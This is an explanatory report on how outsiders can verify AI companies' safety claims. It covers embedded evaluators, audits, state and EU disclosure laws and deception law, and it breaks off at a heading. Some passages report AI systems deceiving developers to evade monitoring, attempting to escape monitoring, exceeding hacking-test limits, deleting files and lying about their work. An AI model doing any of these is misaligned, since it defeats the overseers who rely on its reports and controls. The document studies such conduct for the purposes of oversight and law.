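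In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work under these terms. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also asks that evaluators own no shares in the company they assess. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic.

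METR's six-member team uses Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian-language report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes more of the terms. The team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its employees to speak to METR as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports and can demand redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

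METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work is an example of what such access can produce. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

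Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public therefore learned what METR concluded, how confident it was and that evidence had been redacted, but could not reproduce most of the reasoning. The depth of METR's access seems closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, but the assessment examined only one question, while AAL-2 calls for a view of the whole company.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

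- **Apollo Research** has a team of six for four months. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, the team is examining whether models try to undermine human control and whether their written reasoning would reveal it.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected test records, starting in early December.
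- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Goodfire** will help to monitor and debug training. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, though it will publish some of them. To Mowshowitz this looks much like contract work.

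| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the task |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A set topic for each assessor |
| Redaction | Categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information |
| Delay | No veto over publication | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
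| Right to publish | METR publishes its own assessments | Assessors publish, with limits that vary between them |

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant more, although Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

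The rules on conversations could affect what the public learns. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that an important monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently, for example from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also discourages candour. If an engineer whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the team, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news might well say nothing.

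Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because outsiders have no other way to test those models. But Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, so the arrangement could be more useful to the committee than to the public.

Delays are harder to compare. METR finished its eleven weeks at Anthropic on 29 October and published on 5 November, so the company's review of the text delayed publication by a week at most. OpenAI's assessors had published no reports by early December. A short delay can be sensible if a report describes a security hole the company has not yet fixed, but a delay until after a product launch would defeat much of the purpose of the audit.

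### From invitation to legal duty

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Companies sometimes turn outside testers away. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

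An Illinois law, SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law of this kind. A careful company will no longer have to worry that a rival is saving money by refusing audits altogether. But developers make several major releases a year, so the value of each yearly report will depend partly on whether auditors must return when something important changes.

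A legal duty to be audited also gives companies an incentive to hire the most lenient auditor available. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would rely on licensed verification organisations. Licensing discourages this kind of shopping around, because a verifier that approves whatever its clients send can lose its licence. The licensing authority then needs enough expertise to recognise a bad audit.

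Brundage and colleagues propose a separate nonprofit body to oversee auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The government would give final approval to the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Private firms and nonprofits would carry out the audits, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. The researchers also do not want a single institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. Accounting scandals such as Enron are a reason to worry about whether auditors would report honestly on companies that pay them.

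### Cost, security and missing standards

The cost of audits is easy to exaggerate. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time, a negligible expense for a company that spends billions on computing. Auditing every major risk at a company would cost many times more, and AAL-4 would cost more still, but Brundage and colleagues do not recommend the highest levels for everyone. They would match the level to the danger and automate the routine checks. Finding enough qualified auditors may be harder than paying for them. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a new auditor cannot become an expert in frontier AI within a few months, however much a company pays.

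Security is a more serious objection, since each outsider who can reach a model's weights or code gives thieves another target. METR (2026) has disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information. Outside testing can also go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two external partners had found cases of its models exceeding the intended limits of hacking tests, partly because of how the tests were set up.

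One reply to concerns about confidentiality is to keep sensitive material on the company's premises. METR's staff use Anthropic's laptops in Anthropic's offices, and OpenAI's protocol requires a secure environment on its premises. Brundage and colleagues add that a company could show its most sensitive records to only a few members of an audit team, or let an AI system summarise material that no outsider should read. Companies in other industries already share secrets with accountants, possible buyers and the hackers they hire to test their defences. These precautions address much of the concern, but they also weaken the audit. A company that owns the auditors' laptops may be able to see which files they open, and an AI summary is only useful if the auditors have reason to trust it.

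The lack of agreed standards is a harder objection to answer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training has taught the model to do well on those tests. An auditor who certified a company's claim about loss of control would make it seem more precise than it is.

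This objection is weaker against claims about concrete facts. An auditor does not need to settle how to measure alignment before checking whether weights have left a server, whether a monitor was running or whether a company followed its own release procedure. There are also some rules for evaluators. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives recommendations for designing tests, and Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Both help readers judge how evaluators worked, though they do not settle how safe a model has to be.

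For the broader claims, Cotra wants outsiders to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about the risks, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could copy methods that work, independent researchers could challenge the conclusions, and common standards could develop from the results. Publication would also make it easier to tell which evaluators were competent. This approach suits embedded evaluation because evaluators inside a company can look for evidence that no existing claim covers.

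However, it conflicts with the secrecy that persuades companies to let evaluators in. METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress was the kind of investigation Cotra has in mind, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. But if this many become normal, outsiders will have to rely on the evaluators' judgement where experts disagree most.

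## The case for laws on safety disclosure

Embedded evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies agreed to it. The companies also decide most of what their voluntary safety documents contain, so they can keep a promise vague, rewrite it or stop publishing it. A statute can specify what a company must disclose, to whom and by when. It can also make a false statement an offence in itself, whereas a private fraud claim usually requires a victim who relied on the statement and suffered a loss.

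Outsiders can also compare compulsory reports with a company's other statements. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) gives an example involving self-driving cars. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but federal and state rules required it to report what had happened. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a court let key claims proceed after comparing the regulatory record with the public statements.

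The court also allowed claims over Cruise's use of the term "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines it. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, expect statutory definitions to expose AI companies to similar claims. A company that says its "catastrophic risk" is low may have to defend that statement under the legal definition.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

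The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

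A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The law does not set the thresholds or specify what a company must do when a model crosses one.

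Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Smaller companies only have to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information satisfies the rule. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later check what they removed.

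Outsiders have more trouble learning about models that only a company's own staff use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure rules while amending the bill, so the state learns something about internal models that the public does not.

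### Incidents and false statements

Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury;
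- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

This definition leaves out some serious events. A break-in like those by Anthropic's models during its hacking tests would meet one of the first three descriptions only if it hurt somebody or caused damage on a catastrophic scale, and the fourth only if the model had deceived its developer. California's lawmakers chose some of these limits deliberately. According to the Assembly's analysis, they narrowed certain categories to incidents that result in actual harm.

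A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its own framework. Neither ban is limited to the required documents, so both could apply to a launch page or an interview.

There is an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose Anthropic had publicly cited its sealed hacking tests in June 2026 as a precaution against catastrophic cyberattacks. Its staff sincerely believed the tests were sealed, so the dispute would be over whether it was reasonable to rely on an outside firm's set-up without trying to reach the internet from inside.

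The exception makes the ban harder to enforce, but without it a company could break the law through an honest mistake about a subject that experts barely understand. Its lawyers would probably tell executives to say nothing about catastrophic risk, and the public would lose some useful warnings. Some lawyers may give that advice even with the exception, but the public would lose less because the law requires large companies to include their risk assessments in the compulsory reports.

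### Protection for employees

SB 53 has no routine inspections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will have to depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties. An employee who knows that a published statement is false may be the only person able to report it.

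The law protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's disclosure rules. The company cannot punish them for this or use a contract to silence them. For example, if an engineer in this group discovered that a monitor required by the company's framework had been off for a week, they could tell the attorney general without the company's approval.

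An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps an employee who can show suspicious timing but has no access to the manager's private messages.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and update each person who makes one every month. They must share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, but must leave out any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report. Directors therefore have a legal right to learn of problems that executives might prefer to keep from them.

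The protection covers only some workers. A salesperson who overhears that a risk report is false is not covered, though California's general whistleblower law may still help. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to the Assembly's analysis, even though contractors may see the same logs as employees.

### New York, Connecticut and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats much of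 SB 53 almost word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the ban on false statements and the good-faith exception.

The biggest difference in incident reporting is speed. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot postpone its report by stretching out an investigation whose result it already expects.

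New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the system. Large developers must file a statement identifying their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and they share the office's costs. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for new kinds of information without waiting for the legislature. But the act has no whistleblower section like California's.

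The Connecticut General Assembly took almost the opposite approach in *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), also known as SB 5, whose provisions on frontier models mainly protect employees. By January 2027, large developers must have an anonymous channel for warnings about catastrophic risk. At least once a quarter, they must give officers and directors each report and the updates given to the person who made it. The statute requires companies to share the reports themselves, although Pao and colleagues describe what is shared as summaries. A director could read what an engineer wrote, including details that a manager's summary might soften.

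This adds little for a company that already follows California's rules, and Connecticut's law is narrower in one respect. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a model evading the control of its developer or user. An employee worried about loss of control would have to explain how it could lead to a weapon, a cyberattack or a serious crime.

CBIA, a Connecticut business group, objected in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* to adding special whistleblower rules for AI to the state's existing protections for employees. The rules do overlap, but general whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. A company could run a dangerous training experiment without breaking any law, and SB 5 also protects employees who warn about such experiments.

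The European Union's AI Act regulates conduct as well as disclosure. It has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, but the public may never see much of this material.

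The Act defines a serious incident for AI systems, meaning finished products, but this reporting duty falls on companies that provide the underlying models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that reading the definition too literally could defeat the duty's purpose. The paper's preferred reading follows the law's aims, an approach the code of practice also supports.

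| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Deadline | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ calculations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State attorney general |
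| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar publication duties and ban on false statements; file an ownership statement | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State attorney general; financial services office for ownership statements |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Same as California | Protect whistleblowers; provide an anonymous channel; share reports with officers and directors | Reports shared at least quarterly | State attorney general |
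| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; keep records for regulators | Incidents: "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | European Commission |

### Which claims the laws reach

The American laws are strongest on claims about present facts. If a company falsely says it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, the statement would clearly fall under the California and New York bans. EU law addresses public statements less directly, but the Commission can fine a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request.

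Many safety claims fall outside the American definition of catastrophic risk. For example, other laws would normally cover a false claim about how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice. A borderline case is OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra drew half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model. A regulator could argue that the statement was about catastrophic risk, or OpenAI's management of it, if some of the flags concerned attempts to escape monitoring. The argument would be much weaker if the flags mostly concerned an agent deleting files or lying about its work.

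State laws partly protect safety commitments. A promise in a safety framework becomes a legal duty in California, and in New York from January, because a large developer must comply with what it publishes. But the company still writes the promise, and the statute does not define loose terms such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized". A company can also weaken a promise if it publishes the change and a justification on time, though this at least lets readers see the change and judge the reason for it.

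The laws do not cover most forecasts, because a prediction that AI will cure a disease, replace office workers or conduct research by a certain date is usually not a statement about catastrophic risk. A warning about future danger could be one if it concerns the company's own models. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet within six months. This claim was about AI in general, so it may fall outside the ban. A sincere forecast with reasonable grounds would also qualify for the exception, even if it proved wrong.

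### The legislation Amodei proposes

Anthropic initially favoured transparency laws over stricter ones. Amodei explained in June 2026 that a few years earlier nobody knew exactly what form AI's dangers would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules written then might have created a lot of paperwork but little safety, so disclosure came first as a way to learn more.

Quartz (2026) reported that by June Anthropic had gone further, asking Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks. The rules would cover companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The catastrophic risks in the proposal included AI speeding up its own development, which SB 53 does not list as one.

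Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined legislation with five elements:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would have to assess the dangers of their models, building on rules such as California's.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Outsiders would check the models and the companies' work.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Assessors would work inside the companies, as METR does at Anthropic.
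4. **Speed limits.** These would prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever stronger successors largely by themselves. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The rules would slow progress in the most capable models to give safety work time to keep up.

The plan would also let the government block risky training. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. The second and third elements matter most for checking safety claims, because they would supply the verification that SB 53 lacks. A company could no longer avoid an embarrassing assessment by ending its agreement with the evaluator. The speed limits serve a different purpose, since they would restrict what companies do even if all their statements were true.

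### Do safety laws protect the leading companies?

Some critics suspect that the companies asking for regulation want to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption from competition law were "asking for barriers to entry" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Amodei had just asked for rival companies to be allowed to agree on a slower pace of development, which competition law might otherwise forbid. Ferguson said he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage.

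The economic argument is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that the required documents cost $2 million a year to prepare. This would be 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but only 0.004% for one earning $50 billion. The larger company also has more staff to negotiate with regulators and influence the details of their rules. If regulators could also block training, a new competitor might lose months waiting for a decision.

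Supporters reply that the existing laws exempt small companies from most duties. According to Lawfare, Amodei cites the $500 million thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a way to limit collateral damage, but startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. For instance, a large customer might demand the same documents from every supplier. But that would be a much smaller obstacle than needing the state's permission to train a model.

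The origin of SB 53 also suggests that large companies did not simply write it for themselves. Its sponsors included the advocacy groups Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project. Before passing the bill, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Those changes made the law less burdensome for the biggest developers without making it harder for newcomers to compete.

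Other critics want regulation but distrust Amodei's version of it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

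These objections call for different remedies. If the rules would keep out new competitors, lawmakers should keep them light and the thresholds high. If the leading companies are designing their own supervision, lawmakers may need stricter rules and regulators who do not depend on those companies for advice. A duty to publish accurate information largely avoids both objections, because it informs competitors, researchers and voters and requires no exemption from competition law. The objections are stronger against Amodei's speed limits, because a mandatory slowdown could preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead when it begins.

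### State laws or one federal rule

Opponents of state AI laws, including the Trump administration, want a single national rule instead. Frontier models are sold across the country, so each new state law can affect the same product. A company could already have to report the same incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, and different definitions in other states could add to the work. A large state can also set policy for people who never elected its legislature. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

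So far, the state laws conflict less than the word "patchwork" suggests. New York copied most of California's text, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline can send California the same facts well before California's deadline. Both states can also let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead, provided it is at least roughly as strict as their own. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides (pre-empts) it. The burden on companies would grow if more states wrote their own definitions and forms, as Connecticut has begun to do.

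Defenders of state laws also argue that there is little federal law to replace them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may try again, though the White House could resist. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's own plan has had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

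A federal law could set a minimum that states may exceed, or it could bar states from requiring more. Copying SB 53 as a minimum would extend California's rules to the whole country, but copying it as a maximum could cancel New York's faster deadline and Illinois's future audit requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes using SB 53 as the single national standard because the law has no systematic way to check compliance, and quotes Newsom's admission that it "does a little, not enough". A national rule with independent checks would answer much of that objection without making companies file a different form in each state.

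## The case for using existing law against deception

The general law against deception covers what SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out, including claims by companies with smaller models and claims unrelated to catastrophic risk. It bars companies from deceiving customers to make a sale or investors to raise money, whatever they are selling, so a court can hear a case without first defining AI. SB 53's ban took effect less than a year ago, while the FTC's test for deception dates from 1983 and draws on older decisions. More people can also enforce the general law than can enforce SB 53. The FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, which regulates US investment markets), state attorneys general and shareholders can all bring deception cases, so a company that persuades one of them not to act may still face a case from another.

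### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a company breaks this rule if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, on a point that matters to the consumer's choice. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was fooled. If a company aims a claim at doctors or children, the FTC considers how a reasonable doctor or child would understand it. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one.

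The FTC presumes that explicit claims and information about safety matter to consumers. Its test for deception doesn't require proof that the company knew its claim was wrong. If Anthropic had advertised its sealed hacking tests to customers in June 2026, its staff's good faith might have helped it under SB 53, but would not have made the advertisement accurate under section 5.

Fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline. A launch page that calls a model safe could therefore be deceptive even if the system card contains the necessary warnings. The FTC is more tolerant of opinions, provided that consumers understand whose they are and what their limits are. But a company's judgement that a model poses "very low" risk could be deceptive if the people who approved it did not believe it, or if it implied tests that nobody had run.

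These rules also protect business customers, who buy much of what frontier developers sell. *“Operation AI Comply” 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that many of the FTC's recent AI cases concern claims made to other businesses.

California's unfair competition law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and misleading advertising. A practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company meant no harm. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can base a claim on a breach of another law. State and local prosecutors can sue, as can people who have lost money or property. Pao and colleagues note that California's attorney general has said existing state law applies to companies that develop or use AI. Other states have similar statutes, which a group of attorneys general used to sue OpenAI in October 2026, according to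 Curi (2026), in *Scoop*.

### Defrauding investors

The main federal rule on securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, bans false statements of important facts. It also bans leaving out facts that people need in order not to be misled by what the company did say. An investor who sues must show that:

- the statement was false or misleading, and the truth would have significantly changed the information available to a reasonable investor;
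- the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless, which usually means ignoring several obvious warning signs;
- the statement was connected to the purchase or sale of securities, and the investor relied on it;
- the investor lost money, and the deception caused the loss.

At the start of a case, the investor must describe facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness, usually before they can demand the company's internal documents. Reliance is easier to show if the company is listed on a stock exchange. Courts generally presume that the share price reflects public statements, so an investor who paid that price does not need to have read them. An investor in a private company usually has to prove what they were told and that they acted on it.

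The rule covers private companies too, because it applies whenever someone sells shares. It therefore applied to Anthropic's fundraising long before the company joined the Nasdaq. SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) describes charges against the founder of Nate, a privately held shopping startup. The SEC can prove a case more easily than an investor can because it does not have to show reliance or loss. Under another provision, section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, it can also bring a case over carelessness.

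| Law | Who can sue | Must the speaker have known or been reckless? | Must someone have lost money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | FTC | No | No |
| California's unfair competition law | State and local prosecutors; private plaintiffs | No | Only in private suits |
| Rule 10b-5 | SEC; investors | Yes | Only in investors' suits |
| Securities Act, section 17(a)(2) | SEC | No, carelessness is enough | No |

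### What the Cruise ruling says about vague and technical claims

Courts dismiss some claims as puffery, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. In March 2026, a judge threw out a lawsuit against the carmaker Stellantis partly because many of the disputed statements were "mere corporate puffery", according to Bloomberg Government's *Stellantis Beats Investor Suit Over Alleged Channel Stuffing* (2026). The FTC also generally ignores boasts that ordinary customers would not take seriously. But it once refused to excuse a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerations more believable.

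Technical language is much harder to dismiss as puffery, as the lawsuit over Cruise's self-driving cars illustrates. Investors in General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, sued both companies and several executives. In March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar decided which claims could proceed (FindLaw, *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*). For that purpose she assumed the investors' allegations were true, and she did not decide whether anyone had committed fraud.

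Cruise had said its cars had "Level 4" autonomy, a term from an engineering society's scale. A Level 4 car must do all the driving itself in the conditions it is designed for, and must stop safely if something goes wrong. The investors alleged that remote workers took over part of the driving 2–4% of the time, and that cars regularly stalled in traffic until staff rescued them. Kumar compared these allegations with the engineering definition and found that Cruise's claim was plausibly false.

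"Fully driverless" had no such definition, so Kumar looked at how the companies had used the phrase. They had repeatedly explained that it meant the car had no safety driver, and they had disclosed their use of remote workers. She dismissed the claims about the phrase because the cars were driverless in that sense. She did not call the phrase puffery. A loose term can still be false, but a company's own explanations can give it a meaning that makes it true.

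GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had also allegedly said that Cruise's cars were safer than a human driver. The investors had many examples of the cars driving erratically, but no figures for how erratically people drive. Without a comparison, Kumar could not infer that Barra's statement was false, so she dismissed the claim based on it.

Besides showing that a statement was false, the investors needed evidence of what the speaker knew. A former head of Cruise had said that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop". Judge Kumar accepted that investors could take this to mean no human help at all, but nothing showed that the former head knew about the remote workers' role. The "Level 4" claims survived only against Cruise and two of its executives, Kyle Vogt and Wayne West, who allegedly received monthly figures on how often remote workers stepped in. Barra chaired Cruise's board,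 but the investors could not show that she had seen the damaging data. In February 2026 Kumar released GM and its executives from the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026).

### When filings and marketing disagree

After one of its cars hit a pedestrian in October 2023, Cruise gave journalists a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, and told them the car had stopped immediately after the impact. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, allegedly knew about the dragging by then and had insisted on approving every statement to the media. Judge Kumar let the claims against him and Cruise proceed. Pao and colleagues treat the reports Cruise was required to file as the benchmark that showed its public account was false.

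The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, explains in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging. Cruise gave the regulator the full video that same day but never corrected the report, and later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Comparing the report with the press statement would not have exposed the omission, because it was in both. Other evidence revealed it, including the full video and an outside law firm's investigation. Compulsory reports are therefore most useful when someone can check them against the original records.

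AI companies could contradict themselves in less dramatic ways. Pao and colleagues imagine a company whose transparency report describes incident reporting for one family of models, and whose chief executive then tells investors that it has robust incident reporting for all AI systems built on them. Each statement might sound reasonable alone, but the word "all" would make the second false. California also requires companies to publish information about their training data, which outsiders could compare with advertising about where the data came from. xAI asked a court to suspend that law, but the court refused in March 2026 and xAI appealed.

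California and Connecticut require quarterly whistleblower reports, which could make it easier to prove what executives knew. Pao and colleagues point out that, at least in Connecticut, investors could cite such reports as evidence that a company knew its public account was false. A director who had received a written warning could not easily use Barra's defence. But investors would first have to find out about the warning. In the Cruise case, former employees supplied many of the details. A similar lawsuit over Tesla's self-driving software failed partly because the investors could not identify the documents that Elon Musk had seen.

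### Two invented safety statements

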